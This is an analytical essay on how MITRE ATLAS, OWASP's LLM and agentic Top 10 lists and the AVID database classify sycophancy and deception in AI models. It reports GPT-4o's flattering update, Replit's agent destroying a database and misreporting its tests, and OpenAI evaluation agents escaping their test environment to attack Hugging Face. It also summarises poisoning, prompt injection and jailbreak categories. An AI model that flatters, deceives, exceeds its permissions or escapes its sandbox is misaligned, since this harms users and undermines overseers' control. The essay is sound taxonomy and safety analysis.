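The last technique doesn't cover what Replit's agent did to Jason Lemkin's database, even though the technique's name fits. It applies only when an attacker is behind the destruction, and nobody was attacking Lemkin.

AI Agent Clickbait depends on something quite close to sycophancy. Zenity explains that agents lack human skepticism and may comply with malicious instructions that seem consistent with their task. They presumably lack that skepticism on pages without malicious instructions too. An honest mistake on a supplier's website could therefore mislead an agent, but a defender would find a technique listed only for the malicious page.

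Cunningham and Dotter explain that agents needed more coverage because they make decisions and act with less human oversight, which creates "new opportunities for adversaries". Zenity goes a little further by suggesting that security leaders ask what happens if an agent behaves "unexpectedly, or maliciously". The five techniques help with that question when an attacker caused the behavior, but much less when the agent's own training did.

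### Hallucination and other near matches

Hallucination is the model tendency that ATLAS covers most clearly. In *Discover LLM Hallucinations* (AML.T0062), adversaries ask language models for software packages, commands, web addresses, organization names or email addresses, and note which of the results don't exist. In *Publish Hallucinated Entities* (AML.T0060), adversaries create an entity that a model invented, so that a later user who follows the model's advice reaches something the adversary controls. Both definitions come from D3FEND, a MITRE catalog of defenses that reproduces entries from an earlier ATLAS release. ATLAS release 2026.07 still refers to Publish Hallucinated Entities by name in its entry on AI Software (AML.T0010.001).

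Case study AML.CS0022, which PromptRiskDB reproduces as *ChatGPT Package Hallucination*, accompanies these techniques. Researchers found that ChatGPT and similar models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. An attacker could publish a malicious package under the invented name and wait for users to download it. The record lists six steps and classifies the case as an exercise. AVID has wider categories than ATLAS, but it has imported ATLAS case studies, so its records can also take the attacker's perspective.

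When a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, the error matters in ATLAS only because an attacker could register the name and get programmers to install malware. The model makes the same error whether or not an attacker has done so, but if nobody has registered the name, a programmer who tries to install the package just gets an error message and loses a few minutes.

The definition of Discover LLM Hallucinations includes one finding about models, which is that different models have produced the same hallucinations. The definition includes it because an adversary who finds one invented name may be able to reach users of several models. A developer trying to reduce hallucination would also need to know how often it happens and on what kinds of question.

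So a catalog can name a tendency in an entry's title without recording it as a flaw. MITRE could add sycophancy in the same way, for instance as a technique for getting refunds from an agreeable chatbot. Such an entry would not cover a chatbot that agrees when a user says they should stop taking their medication.

Two MITRE ATLAS entries on "eroding" integrity both require an adversary, so neither covers GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025, which arose without one. In *Erode AI Model Integrity* (AML.T0031), adversaries degrade a model's performance with adversarial inputs so that confidence in the system falls over time. In *Erode Dataset Integrity* (AML.T0059), they poison or manipulate parts of a dataset to make it less useful and less trusted. The harm in these entries is mostly the time and money people waste correcting errors or doing automated work by hand, whereas a user who believes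 a flattering answer may never notice an error to correct.

The nearest match for deception is MITRE's sub-technique *Citations* (AML.T0067.000), in which adversaries manipulate the citations in an AI system's response to make it look trustworthy. They may supply a wrong citation, make one up, or attach a correct citation to their own data. Language models also invent citations without an adversary. A reader who sees only the response can't tell whether an adversary or the model's training produced a false citation, but the sub-technique covers only those an adversary produced.

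An adversary could also make a model sycophantic or deceptive on purpose. Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018) covers changes to a model or the components that come with it. Under its sub-technique Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000), adversaries alter the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and may limit the effect to particular topics or facts. Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003), which MITRE added on July 31, 2026, covers changes to the templates and built-in instructions that shape what the model receives, without changing the weights. Either could make a model praise every business plan, and ATLAS would then cover the sycophancy indirectly, as the result of an attack.

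The catalog also has an entry called External Harms, but it is a technique like the others, so it applies only as part of an adversary's plan. The name could easily mislead someone searching ATLAS for a place to file the GPT-4o update, because harm to a chatbot's users is external to the chatbot.

### The incident-sharing form

MITRE also collects reports of AI incidents through an initiative it launched in October 2024 with more than 15 companies. According to MITRE, anyone can submit an incident on a public site, and a community of trusted contributors receives protected, anonymized data about incidents in working AI systems. SecurityWeek adds that MITRE considers organizations for membership in that community after they make a submission. Christina Liaghati, who manages MITRE's work on trustworthy and secure AI, said in IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024) that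 the form has few required fields so that more people will use it.

The initiative's stated scope seems wider than the matrix's. Dark Reading's *MITRE Launches AI Incident Sharing Initiative* describes the initiative's subject as "threats, attacks, and accidents involving AI-enabled systems". An accident doesn't need an adversary, so Replit could plausibly have reported the loss of Lemkin's database. Other descriptions are closer to the matrix. Liaghati told IT Brew that MITRE had seen a growing need for data on how AI systems are being "attacked in the wild", and SecurityWeek describes technically focused reports in STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information.

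The form accepts only incidents, as Longpre and colleagues noted, so a developer who measured a high rate of sycophancy before release could not use it to report that finding. The GPT-4o update might count as an incident after its release, although it differs greatly from the attacks Liaghati had in mind.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how MITRE treats accidents, because only trusted contributors see the shared data. An accident would also be difficult to turn into a public case study, because someone would have to match its steps to techniques, and an event without an adversary may have no matching steps.

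### When the model is the attacker

The problem so far has been that there was no adversary. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity evaluation left their test environment and broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was plainly an attack, but Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) concludes that no human directed it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

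Analysts disagree about what kind of event this was. Futurum Group's *So This Is How AIs Attack* treats the agent as a threat actor, the usual term for whoever is behind an attack. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* emphasizes autonomous systems that operate outside their expected parameters. Resilience's *What OpenAI's AI agent attack on Hugging Face means for defenders* finds no evidence that the models intended harm and, based on OpenAI's account, describes them as pursuing a narrow goal. Analysts also disagree about that goal. Futurum says the agents were trying to get the evaluation's answers, while METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

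ATLAS could label much of what the agents did. Its tactics include getting into a system, exploring it and moving through it, and their descriptions still make sense if the adversary is a model. ATT&CK could label the conventional parts of the intrusion. These labels may cover most of what matters to Hugging Face, since a defender has to stop an intruder whether it is a person or a program. Resilience similarly tells companies that the fundamentals of protecting themselves are already well known.

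OpenAI instead needs to know why agents it had given a test went on to attack another company, how often they would do so under other conditions, and whether a change in training makes it less likely. It couldn't answer any of these questions even from a complete list of techniques. ATLAS takes the adversary's goals as given and catalogs ways of reaching them, which is reasonable when the adversary is a criminal whose goals the defender can't change. Here the developer can, at least in principle, change the agents' goals, which are arguably the main thing that went wrong. OWASP's list for agentic applications has an entry on rogue agents, which is at least about the agent itself.

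The case is also easier for ATLAS to classify than sycophancy or most deception, because the tendency led to actions that look like an ordinary intrusion. Even if an analyst calls GPT-4o the adversary in the April 2025 case, ATLAS has no tactic for telling people what they want to hear. Replit's agent would fit slightly better as an adversary because it destroyed data, but its false statement about the rollback would be hard to classify.

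It is unclear whether MITRE has recorded the Hugging Face event. The newest entries in ATLAS release 2026.07 date from July 31, before METR reported its findings, so a case study using those findings could only appear in a later release. Cunningham and Dotter describe a rapid-response process for major AI events, which would seem to suit this one. MITRE could also record the event in ATT&CK, whose October 2026 release includes new AI-related campaigns and techniques. But MITRE's *Updates* (2026) counts 182 attacker groups in that release, and a swarm of test agents with no person directing it would be an odd addition.

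### A catalog for defenders who expect attackers

The best defense of ATLAS is that it does what MITRE built it to do. *Industry Leaders Expand Threat-Informed Defense to AI-Enabled Systems* (2024), from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, describes ATLAS as a record of adversary tactics and techniques from real attacks and from realistic demonstrations by security teams. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) recommends it for threat modeling, in which a team works out in advance who might attack a system and how. The consultancy has found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a checkbox exercise.

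These uses depend on an attacker whose steps a team can predict. CyberDefenders gives the example of an attacker who queries a company's fraud-detection model to clone it. Once the attack has a name and a number, the company's staff can look up how it works and plan a defense. MITRE and its partners have also written playbooks for imitating attacks, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots. Sycophancy has no sequence of steps to imitate, so adding it to the matrix would probably make ATLAS harder to use without making chatbots more honest.

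This seems right to me as far as the matrix goes, but companies also use ATLAS to judge how secure their AI is.

Zenity suggests that companies measure the maturity of their AI security partly by the percentage of relevant ATLAS techniques they monitor, and it reports that buyers increasingly ask whether vendors map their detections to ATLAS. A company could monitor every relevant technique and still deploy a chatbot that endorses its users' delusions. The measure is reasonable for security, but a customer or board member who sees a high score may not realize that it doesn't cover how the model behaves with honest users.

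## How do the OWASP Top 10 lists treat sycophancy and deception?

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks ten kinds of risk in software built on large language models. OWASP's publications have no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers treat its lists as a baseline, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells tests for AI agents. Unlike an ATLAS entry, which describes something an adversary does, an OWASP entry describes something that can go wrong and doesn't necessarily involve an adversary.

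OWASP published the first edition of its list in 2023, the second, for 2025, in November 2024, and the current third edition on August 3, 2026 (OWASP, 2026). The current edition ranks (1) Prompt Injection, (2) Sensitive Information Disclosure, (3) Excessive Agency, (4) Supply Chain, (5) Data and Model Poisoning, (6) Unbounded Consumption, (7) Misinformation, (8) Hidden Context Exposure, (9) Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and (10) Improper Output Handling.

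None of these titles mentions sycophancy or deception. Misinformation is the closest match for a model that misleads people, and Excessive Agency is the closest for an agent that does damage. Data and Model Poisoning, like its counterpart in ATLAS, covers only cases where somebody tampered with the data or the model, so it doesn't include the GPT-4o update.

### From Overreliance to Misinformation

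The Misinformation entry began in 2023 as Overreliance, which covered people and systems that depend on a model's output without checking it. Its premise was that models make mistakes and that much of the fault lies with whoever trusts them. On that view, a user who believed GPT-4o's praise for a bad plan was relying on it too much.

OWASP renamed the entry for the 2025 edition, and Respan describes the change as a shift in focus from the user's behavior to the output. *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* supports that description. It defines misinformation as "false or misleading information that appears credible" and calls it a core vulnerability for applications that rely on language models. It now treats overreliance as a "related issue" that makes the effects worse.

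OWASP names hallucination as a major cause and explains that models fill gaps in their training data with statistical patterns. Biased training data and incomplete information can also contribute. The entry gives four kinds of example:

- Factual inaccuracies: Air Canada's chatbot misinformed travelers, and the airline lost a lawsuit over it.
- Unsupported claims: ChatGPT invented legal cases, which caused trouble in court.
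- Misrepresentation of expertise: chatbots suggested uncertainty about health questions where there was none, so users thought that unsupported treatments were still under debate.
- Unsafe code: models recommend software libraries that are insecure or don't exist.

OWASP then gives two longer scenarios. In one, attackers register package names that coding assistants tend to invent, the same attack that ATLAS records in its case study on ChatGPT. In the other, a company offers a medical diagnosis chatbot that isn't accurate enough, patients are harmed, and the company loses a lawsuit. OWASP states that this failure did not require a malicious attacker but lists it under "Example Attack Scenarios", which suggests that the template was designed for attacks.

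The medical scenario departs from the usual definition of a vulnerability, because OWASP uses the word even though nobody exploits anything. But the scenario ends with the company's exposure to "reputational and financial damage", and a user who takes bad advice from a flattering chatbot and never complains would cause neither kind of damage. Tuovinen and Halunen's observation that companies think of security as protecting their own assets seems to apply here too.

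The remedies changed less than the definition did. Four of the eight in the 2025 entry are mainly about the system: retrieving verified documents for the model to draw on, fine-tuning it, validating important outputs automatically, and coding securely. The other four are largely about people and still treat the problem as overreliance: having users and trained reviewers cross-check answers, communicating the risks, labeling AI-generated content clearly, and training users in critical thinking.

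The 2026 edition moved Misinformation from ninth place to seventh and widened it again. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the entry now covers output that is wrong, incomplete, unsupported or misleading but believable enough to affect a person's decisions, an automated workflow or an agent's actions. The change reflects how companies now use model output. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that hallucinates a vulnerability and files a critical ticket, which leads an engineer to spend three hours looking for it.

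Trust is therefore central again, as it was in 2023, but now software may be what trusts the output. Respan summarizes the risk as something downstream trusting a wrong answer, not the wrong answer alone. HackerDNA, a company that runs hacking courses, argues in *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* that misinformation "stopped being a user-trust problem" once model output began to drive tool calls and feed other agents. It calls a confident wrong answer that a person double-checks an annoyance. That may be fair for a wrong refund policy, but it is less fair for sycophancy, because people are presumably less inclined to double-check an answer they were hoping for.

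The renumbering also makes a database record or scanner result ambiguous if it cites the number without the year. "LLM09" meant Overreliance in 2023 and Misinformation in 2025, and it now means Vector and Embedding Weaknesses.

### Flattery, half-truths and false statements

The 2026 definition of misinformation covers incomplete output as well as incorrect output. It therefore includes a model that abandons a correct answer because the user objects, and one that lists only the reasons a user's plan might work, even if every reason is true. The 2025 definition could also cover selective truth, since it included "misleading" information, and the health chatbots in its examples misled people by exaggerating doubt. However, Shi and colleagues found that few benchmarks test for omission.

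Flattery is harder to classify. Praise for a hopeless business plan is arguably unsupported, but nobody can check "this is a brilliant idea" against an authoritative source, as they can an airline's refund policy. Some sycophancy conveys hardly any information. Suppose a user writes that she is furious with her sister and about to cut off contact, and the chatbot replies that her anger makes sense and she deserves better. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct, yet the reply may push her toward a decision she regrets. OpenAI's description of the GPT-4o update, which mentions fueling anger and urging impulsive actions, is mostly about such replies.

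The Misinformation category covers sycophancy indirectly and unevenly. In terms of the grid that Ye and colleagues use, it fits agreement on factual questions well, praise of a user's abilities poorly, and validation of a user's emotions barely at all.

Even where the definition fits sycophancy, the listed causes don't fit it very well. The 2025 entry lists hallucination, bias in the training data and incomplete information. For 2026, Infosecurity Magazine mentions hallucinations, ambiguous prompts and biased data. Unlike a model that hallucinates because it lacks the right answer, a sycophantic model may have the right answer and abandon it because training rewarded agreement.

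This affects which remedies work. Retrieval helps a model that doesn't know the refund policy, but a model that has the correct policy can still concede when a customer insists. A company could therefore follow the advice on retrieval and greatly reduce hallucination without making its chatbot any less agreeable. Automatic validation is more promising, since a separate check of the final answer against the policy would catch the concession whatever caused it. Fine-tuning might also help if the developer tunes for resistance to pressure as well as accuracy on neutral questions.

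*Misinformation Vulnerability in LLM*, a page by the security training provider SecureFlag, comes closer to describing sycophancy, though it doesn't use the word. The page doesn't name an edition, but its definition closely matches the 2026 one. It says attackers can use ordinary-looking claims to make a model assert something false. It also recommends testing that an application does not treat "user assertions as ground truth", and gives an unauthorized refund as one possible result of doing so. This is essentially the case of the refund chatbot that gives in to a dishonest customer. The same test would catch a chatbot that accepts an honest customer's mistake, so it measures something close to the propensity, at least in systems where agreement leads to an action.

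The Misinformation category also covers much deception indirectly. A coding agent that reports that tests passed when they failed has produced false output that looks credible. Respan notes that misinformation in agentic systems is usually an incorrect state that a later component relies on. A false test report fits this description because a deployment tool might act on it.

The definition doesn't refer to what the model knew or was trying to achieve. That makes the category easy to apply, because a record-keeper doesn't need the evidence of goals and internal representations that Shi and colleagues require for strategic deception. But it puts honest mistakes and deliberate falsehoods under the same label, though they need different remedies. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP recommends having the model verify claims before it acts. This should work reasonably well on honest mistakes,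 but it is much less reassuring if the model also misreports its checks, as Replit's agent did with a unit test. SecureFlag's advice is safer in that case. It recommends checking the actual state of the resource from an authoritative source before a consequential action, instead of relying on the model's earlier statement.

Filing sycophancy under Prompt Injection would be a stretch, though on a literal reading that category might cover some sycophancy better than Misinformation does. Infosecurity Magazine gives the definition as input from a legitimate user or a malicious actor that alters the model's behavior in ways the developer did not intend. By that wording, OWASP's best-known attack category doesn't strictly require malice, and it includes a user who gets the model to drop a correct answer by saying "I'm fairly sure you're wrong." But OWASP's defenses address a model's failure to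 separate trusted instructions from untrusted ones, and a user who expresses doubt hasn't given an instruction. The definition fits even less well when the model flatters everybody from the first message.

### Excessive Agency and agents that ignore instructions

Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third in 2026. Respan paraphrases it as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, "regardless of what caused the model to misbehave". The category covers a model that acts against its instructions, whether an attacker manipulated it, it misinterpreted the task, or training gave it a tendency to proceed anyway.

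The entry's three root causes, however, all concern what the developer gave the agent. Excessive functionality means a tool can do more than the task needs, such as a mail reader that can also send mail. Excessive permissions means a feature that only reads data connects through an account that can change or delete it. Excessive autonomy means the agent can take a high-impact action without anyone confirming it.

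Replit's agent fits well. It had write access to live data, and no technical control enforced Lemkin's instruction to freeze the code. Respan explains that OWASP's mitigations belong in the application, not the prompt. They give each operation only the privilege it needs and send privileged calls through ordinary, predictable code that checks them again before they run. Masad's separation of the development and production databases was roughly this kind of remedy.

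With that separation in place, the agent could still have invented users and misreported its tests. Excessive Agency covers the damage an agent can do, so it barely applies to an agent that gives false reports while staying within its permissions. The entry also applies equally to agents with very different tendencies. HackerDNA points out that a read-only feature with write credentials is a finding under this entry before the tester sends any prompts. Two agents with the same write credentials would both have the flaw, even if one ignored instructions in one session out of ten and the other never did.

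This is a strength for security teams because no amount of testing can make them certain that an agent will never disobey, but they can confirm in an afternoon that its account cannot delete the production database. Invicti quotes the 2026 edition's advice: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." The project leads want developers to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model fails.

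The advice works when harm passes through a tool, because the system can block the tool call. In the GPT-4o case, the harm came from what people read, so there was no tool call to block and the only thing to fix was the model (or, for one night, its system prompt). The word "fooled" also describes an attack better than a model's own tendency. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, more broadly recommends assuming that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled", but his remedy is also to put enforceable controls around what systems can access, decide and do.

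In the same announcement, Rick Caccia, who runs the security company WitnessAI, puts the change of emphasis more strongly, describing the question for security as shifting "from what a model can say to what a system can do". Sycophancy is nearly always a matter of what a model says. If Caccia is right about where the field is going, security teams may pay less attention to it as agents become more common, even though the same agreeable models will run those agents. Outside testers may also have little reason to look for it. HackerDNA warns its students that many bug bounty programs still exclude model behavior, or accept prompt injection only when the tester can show an effect on a connected system.

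### Votes and incidents in the 2026 ranking

Earlier editions ranked risks by the judgment of practitioners alone. For 2026, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to read the records, 6,639 of which had enough detail to sort. The final ranking gives three-quarters of the weight to the practitioners' vote and one-quarter to the incident data, so that a single year of imperfect data could not overturn the judgment of hundreds of people.

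Misinformation had the largest gap between its rank in the practitioner vote, which was near the bottom, and its rank in the incident record, which was near the top. Invicti suspects that many teams still picture a chatbot with a human reader when they judge the risk, and thinks seventh place is probably too low.

By contrast, practitioners ranked Prompt Injection first, but on raw incident counts it would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to what it calls a defense effect, in which companies work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. The vote and the incident record broadly agreed on Excessive Agency. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity goes further and calls it the risk on which the two agree most clearly. Of the two entries closest to model behavior, only Misinformation seems to have surprised the voters.

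The published weights don't fully explain the order. If OWASP had averaged ranks using those weights, Prompt Injection, first in the vote and eleventh at best by incidents, would have scored at least 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). Sensitive Information Disclosure, on which the vote and the incidents agreed, would have scored about 2 if both ranked it second, and would have taken first place. OWASP presumably combined scores instead of ranks, or adjusted for the defense effect. Either way, the top of the list reflects expert opinion more than incident counts.

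The Misinformation result is good evidence that credible but wrong output does damage often enough for people to notice and report it. It is much weaker evidence about sycophancy, because someone has to notice and report an event before it enters a database. When a lawyer cites an invented case, a judge notices, there is a named person to report on, and each new incident can produce another record. When a chatbot encourages a user to quit a job, the user may never connect a bad outcome with the conversation, and a satisfied user is even less likely to report anything.

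Counts also depend on what a database treats as one incident. A database that groups reports by event could record the whole GPT-4o update as one incident, even if it had led one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, or 500,000 people, to make a worse decision. A single fabricated court citation could also be one incident, so counting records would give the two equal weight.

Public vulnerability databases mostly hold flaws that someone can exploit, so they would contribute very few cases of sycophancy however common it was. Most of the OWASP project's evidence about it would have come from the AI-harm database. Diffuse harms such as sycophancy may also be more common among the 1,075 records without enough detail to classify, since "the chatbot kept agreeing with me" is a vaguer complaint than "the chatbot invented this case".

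Even a complete count of incidents would not give the rate that defines a propensity flaw, because an incident database doesn't record the conversations in which nothing went wrong. A low count can also have more than one explanation. It may reflect effective defense in the case of prompt injection (OWASP's defense effect), but for sycophancy it could just as easily mean that few people are looking for it.

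The 2026 revision suggests that sycophancy is unlikely to get its own entry in a future edition. According to Respan, the project put new risks into existing entries because thin new categories would have fragmented the list. For example, it put attacks hidden in images and audio under Prompt Injection, and insecure code from coding assistants under Improper Output Handling. Sycophancy would probably be added the same way, as a paragraph under Misinformation.

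### Deceptive agents and misplaced trust

OWASP first published a separate list for AI agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025. According to Respan, the LLM list covers models used as components inside an application, while the agentic list covers models that act as agents and can call tools, keep memory between sessions, and affect other systems. Many real incidents fall near the boundary between the two lists, so OWASP recommends reading both.

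An earlier OWASP guide, *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, from February 2025, has the most direct coverage of deception. Its threat T7, Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors, describes agents that take harmful or disallowed actions and respond deceptively in pursuit of their objectives. "Misaligned" means that the agent behaves differently from how its developers or users want. The threat doesn't require an attacker, because an agent can pursue a legitimate objective in an unacceptable way.

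The December 2025 list doesn't keep this as a separate entry. The nearest entry is Rogue Agents (ASI10), which covers agents that depart from their intended function or authorized scope and act harmfully or deceptively. The entry is mainly about how an agent behaves once it has begun to drift, which can happen without an intrusion, although OWASP's definition refers to malicious or compromised agents, which suggests tampering. In one of OWASP's examples, which involves no attacker, an agent assigned to cut cloud costs finds that deleting backups is an effective way to do it.

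ASI10 therefore allows for behavior that arises in the agent itself, which ATLAS does not. It would easily cover the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. It would also cover Replit's agent reasonably well, since that agent exceeded its authority and then gave a false account of the recovery options. The drawback is that deception is now one feature of a rogue agent and no longer part of a threat's name. An agent that stays within its scope and does most of its work properly but overstates its test results is deceptive by Shi and colleagues' definition, but few people would call it rogue.

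Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09) is closer to sycophancy. OWASP observes that people trust agents that seem fluent, expert and emotionally perceptive, and the entry covers the use of that trust to steer their decisions or obtain information from them. The exploiter can be an adversary or an agent whose own design is at fault. A flattering agent that leads its user to approve a bad payment would fit. The entry resembles the 2023 Overreliance entry in some ways, but it focuses on how the agent invites trust rather than on the user trusting too much.

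ASI09 still covers sycophancy only indirectly, because it is defined by how someone or something exploits the user's trust, and an agent can be sycophantic without gaining anything by it. ASI09 is the entry that best describes how the update could have misled people, but it is on the list for agents. Most people in April 2025 used GPT-4o to talk, and OWASP puts chatbots that only talk on the LLM list, where the only relevant entry is Misinformation.

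## What does AVID file under ethics or performance, and what has it recorded?

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) keeps records on named models and products, so it can include a finding that a particular model gave in to its users in a particular share of conversations, unlike OWASP's lists, which rank kinds of risk. AVID doesn't require an attacker, and the three domains in its taxonomy are Security, Ethics and Performance. None of the 740 reports in the March 23, 2026 copy of its listing has "sycophancy" in its title, though AVID ought to be one of the easiest places to file a measurement of it.

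### Reports and vulnerabilities

AVID's *Database* contains reports, which each document a single occurrence of a failure with evidence, and vulnerabilities, which each document a failure that recurs. For example, a 2023 report is titled "ChatGPT links wrong authors to papers", and a vulnerability from the same year that seems to go with it covers ChatGPT's false or incomplete references to scientific literature in general.

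AVID's *Base Classes* divides reports into four types, in increasing order of quantitative evidence:

- Issue: a qualitative evaluation of one sample or a handful.
- Advisory: a qualitative evaluation based on several incidents.
- Measurement: a quantitative evaluation with data and a metric.
- Detection: a measurement that a threshold or a statistical test marks as critical.

This suits propensity flaws well. A screenshot of a chatbot praising a hopeless business plan would be an issue. A sycophancy rate over several hundred conversations would be a measurement, or a detection if it exceeded a set limit, such as one in a model card.

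AVID has also recorded tendencies from the beginning. In *Introducing AVID v0.1*, Majumdar announced a first release with 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports. The five reports numbered 2022 all concern bias, such as gender bias in how bert-base-uncased, an early language model, completes sentences. Testers measure this kind of bias as a rate over many prompts, and it can occur without an attacker. AVID labels all five reports as detections, a type it has not used for any report since.

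### The Ethics and Performance codes

AVID's taxonomy has two views. According to AVID's *Introduction*, the effect view is for auditors who assess a system's risks, and the lifecycle view is for developers who build systems. The effect view is also called the SEP view, after its domains of Security, Ethics and Performance. The lifecycle view has six stages: Business Understanding (L01), Data Understanding (L02), Data Preparation (L03), Model Development (L04), Evaluation (L05) and Deployment (L06). AVID's *Taxonomy Library* takes these stages from a standard description of data-mining projects.

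One record can have tags from several domains. AVID's *Schema* uses Tay, the Twitter bot that trolls taught to produce hate speech, as its example. AVID gave that record a Security code for the trolls' method (S0601, Ingest Poisoning) and two Ethics codes for the bot's output (E0101, Group Fairness, and E0301, Toxicity). AVID also tagged the record with the Deployment stage.

Neither of the Ethics codes in AVID's Tay entry fits sycophancy, because flattery need not be toxic or treat groups differently. A misinformation label under Ethics would have the same limits as OWASP's Misinformation entry.

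AVID's *Performance* has 16 subcategories:

| Category | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| P0100 Data issues | P0101 Data drift; P0102 Concept drift; P0103 Data entanglement; P0104 Data quality issues; P0105 Feedback loops |
| P0200 Model issues | P0201 Resilience/stability; P0202 OOD generalization (performance on data unlike the training data); P0203 Scaling; P0204 Accuracy |
| P0300 Privacy | P0301 Anonymization; P0302 Randomization; P0303 Encryption |
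| P0400 Safety | P0401 Psychological safety; P0402 Physical safety; P0403 Socioeconomic safety; P0404 Environmental safety |

None of these names sycophancy or deception. The closest is Accuracy (P0204), which AVID defines as "Model performance accurately reflects realistic expectations". A model that drops a correct answer because the user objects is less accurate than its users could reasonably expect, and so is a coding agent that reports that tests passed when they failed. Praise and sympathy fit this code poorly, as they do OWASP's entry.

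AVID defines Psychological Safety (P0401) as safety from unwanted digital content and gives NSFW material as the example. The category's name seems a closer match for the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI said fueled anger and reinforced negative emotions, but the definition is a poor fit because people often want sycophantic replies.

Two other codes fit parts of the problem that AVID may not have had in mind. Resilience/stability (P0201) means that a small change in the input should not affect the output. A model is unstable in this sense if it answers a question correctly but gives the opposite answer when the user adds "I think it's the other one". Instability arguably describes sycophancy on factual questions better than inaccuracy does.

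AVID's feedback loops code (P0105) covers cases where an AI system affects the data developers later collect and they don't account for that effect. OpenAI's use of user ratings as a reward signal fits that definition, so the code describes a plausible cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy but not the sycophancy itself.

A tester with a good measurement of sycophancy could therefore justify filing it under at least three codes, and another tester with the same finding might choose a different one. Anyone who later searched AVID by code would have to try them all.

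Fewer categories fit deception. Accuracy covers false statements but, like OWASP's Misinformation entry, doesn't separate honest mistakes from deliberate falsehoods. It also fits poorly when a model misleads someone with true statements.

The lifecycle codes could be useful for both sycophancy and deception because they can separate where a failure started from where someone found it. OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to training (L04), its tests missed the problem (L05), and users encountered it after release (L06). Whether a record shows this distinction depends on how AVID applies the codes.

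### The March 2026 rebuild

AVID relaunched in March 2026 with a narrower scope. Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* explains that the database now covers general-purpose AI, which includes open-weight generative models, closed systems such as ChatGPT, developer tools, and complete applications and agents. AVID previously covered any machine learning system, and its legacy entries include a warehouse robot that ruptured a can of bear spray and the crashes involving MCAS, an aircraft control system. GPT-4o and Replit's agent are still within the new scope, so the narrowing doesn't explain why AVID has so little on behavior like theirs.

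Majumdar's examples indicate the direction AVID is taking. He argues that many consequential AI failures now happen at the level of the whole system, and he cites three: a path traversal flaw in DB-GPT, which lets an outsider reach files outside the intended folder; an authorization bypass in the tool Lunary; and a prompt injection in GPT Academic that lets an attacker run code. A security team would recognize all three as vulnerabilities under the usual definition.

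AVID used to map every record to the SEP view, but the rebuild also made that view one of several schemes in a Taxonomy Library. The same record can now also have a CVSS score (a standard rating of how severe a software vulnerability is), a MITRE ATLAS technique or a company's own categories. A contributor could add a taxonomy that names sycophancy. According to AVID, adding a taxonomy only requires writing and submitting a file in a format from MISP, a system for tagging cybersecurity threats. Of the two outside schemes that Majumdar names, ATLAS has no category for sycophancy without an attacker, and CVSS measures severity and doesn't describe behavior.

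AVID has stopped publishing new vulnerability records and now files all new submissions as reports. Majumdar says this is because the community does not yet have a broadly accepted definition of an AI vulnerability, and he wants to work with other organizations on one. The pause seems reasonable because the existing definitions leave so much open. It also avoids further criticism of the kind Tuovinen and Halunen made of the record on ChatGPT's word choice, which is still listed as a legacy entry.

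But the pause is a particular problem for propensity flaws, because a propensity is a failure that recurs. The obvious way to record one in AVID would be a single vulnerability record for the tendency and a report for each model tested. At present AVID can hold only the separate reports, and readers have to work out that they belong together.

### What the reports are about

By March 23, 2026, AVID listed 740 reports and 40 vulnerabilities. The vulnerabilities are all legacy entries from 2022 and 2023. Of the reports, 707 have 2026 numbers. Sorted by title, the 740 reports divide up as follows:

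| Kind of report | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results from garak, an automated scanner | 511 | 69% |
| Software vulnerabilities with a CVE number | 93 | 13% |
| Jailbreaks and prompt injections | 66 | 9% |
| Other security reports | 30 | 4% |
| Benchmark results from Inspect, an evaluation tool | 30 | 4% |
| Everything else | 10 | 1% |

By type, 595 of the reports are measurements, 125 are advisories, 15 are issues and 5 are detections. Measurements are the kind of evidence a propensity flaw requires, and they make up four-fifths of the database, though most of them are about something else.

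Two titles, "Deceptive Forensic Context" and "Screenplay Deception", contain a form of the word "deception". Both name jailbreak tactics, so the deceiver is presumably the person writing the prompt. The legacy entries include a deepfake video of Ukraine's president, which people made to deceive other people.

The legacy entry on false scientific references is closer, at least on the broad definition of deception that Shi and colleagues use. An advisory from January 2025 describes an application that gives users the answer to their math problem in violation of its controls. If the controls were there so that students would do the work themselves, the application put what its users wanted ahead of what was good for them, which is at least related to sycophancy. The advisory's title presents the problem as a broken control.

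Most of the remaining candidates come from garak, which the security researcher Leon Derczynski developed. The scanner sends a model sets of test prompts, called probes, and scores the replies automatically. AVID made garak its first integration, to help fill the database at scale, and explains that the name comes from a smooth-talking, manipulative character in a 1990s television series. (The manipulation is the scanner's job. Most of its probes try to trick the model.)

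AVID has garak results for six models. Five of them have 88 reports each, one per probe, and the sixth, a Mistral model, has 71. For each of the five, 15 reports concern instructions hidden in encodings such as Morse code or Braille, and one concerns whether the model goes along with a false claim. Across all six models, 56 reports are about false output of some kind:

- 6 use misleading.FalseAssertion, which makes false claims to the model.
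- 5 use snowball.GraphConnectivity, which asks about impossible flight routes.
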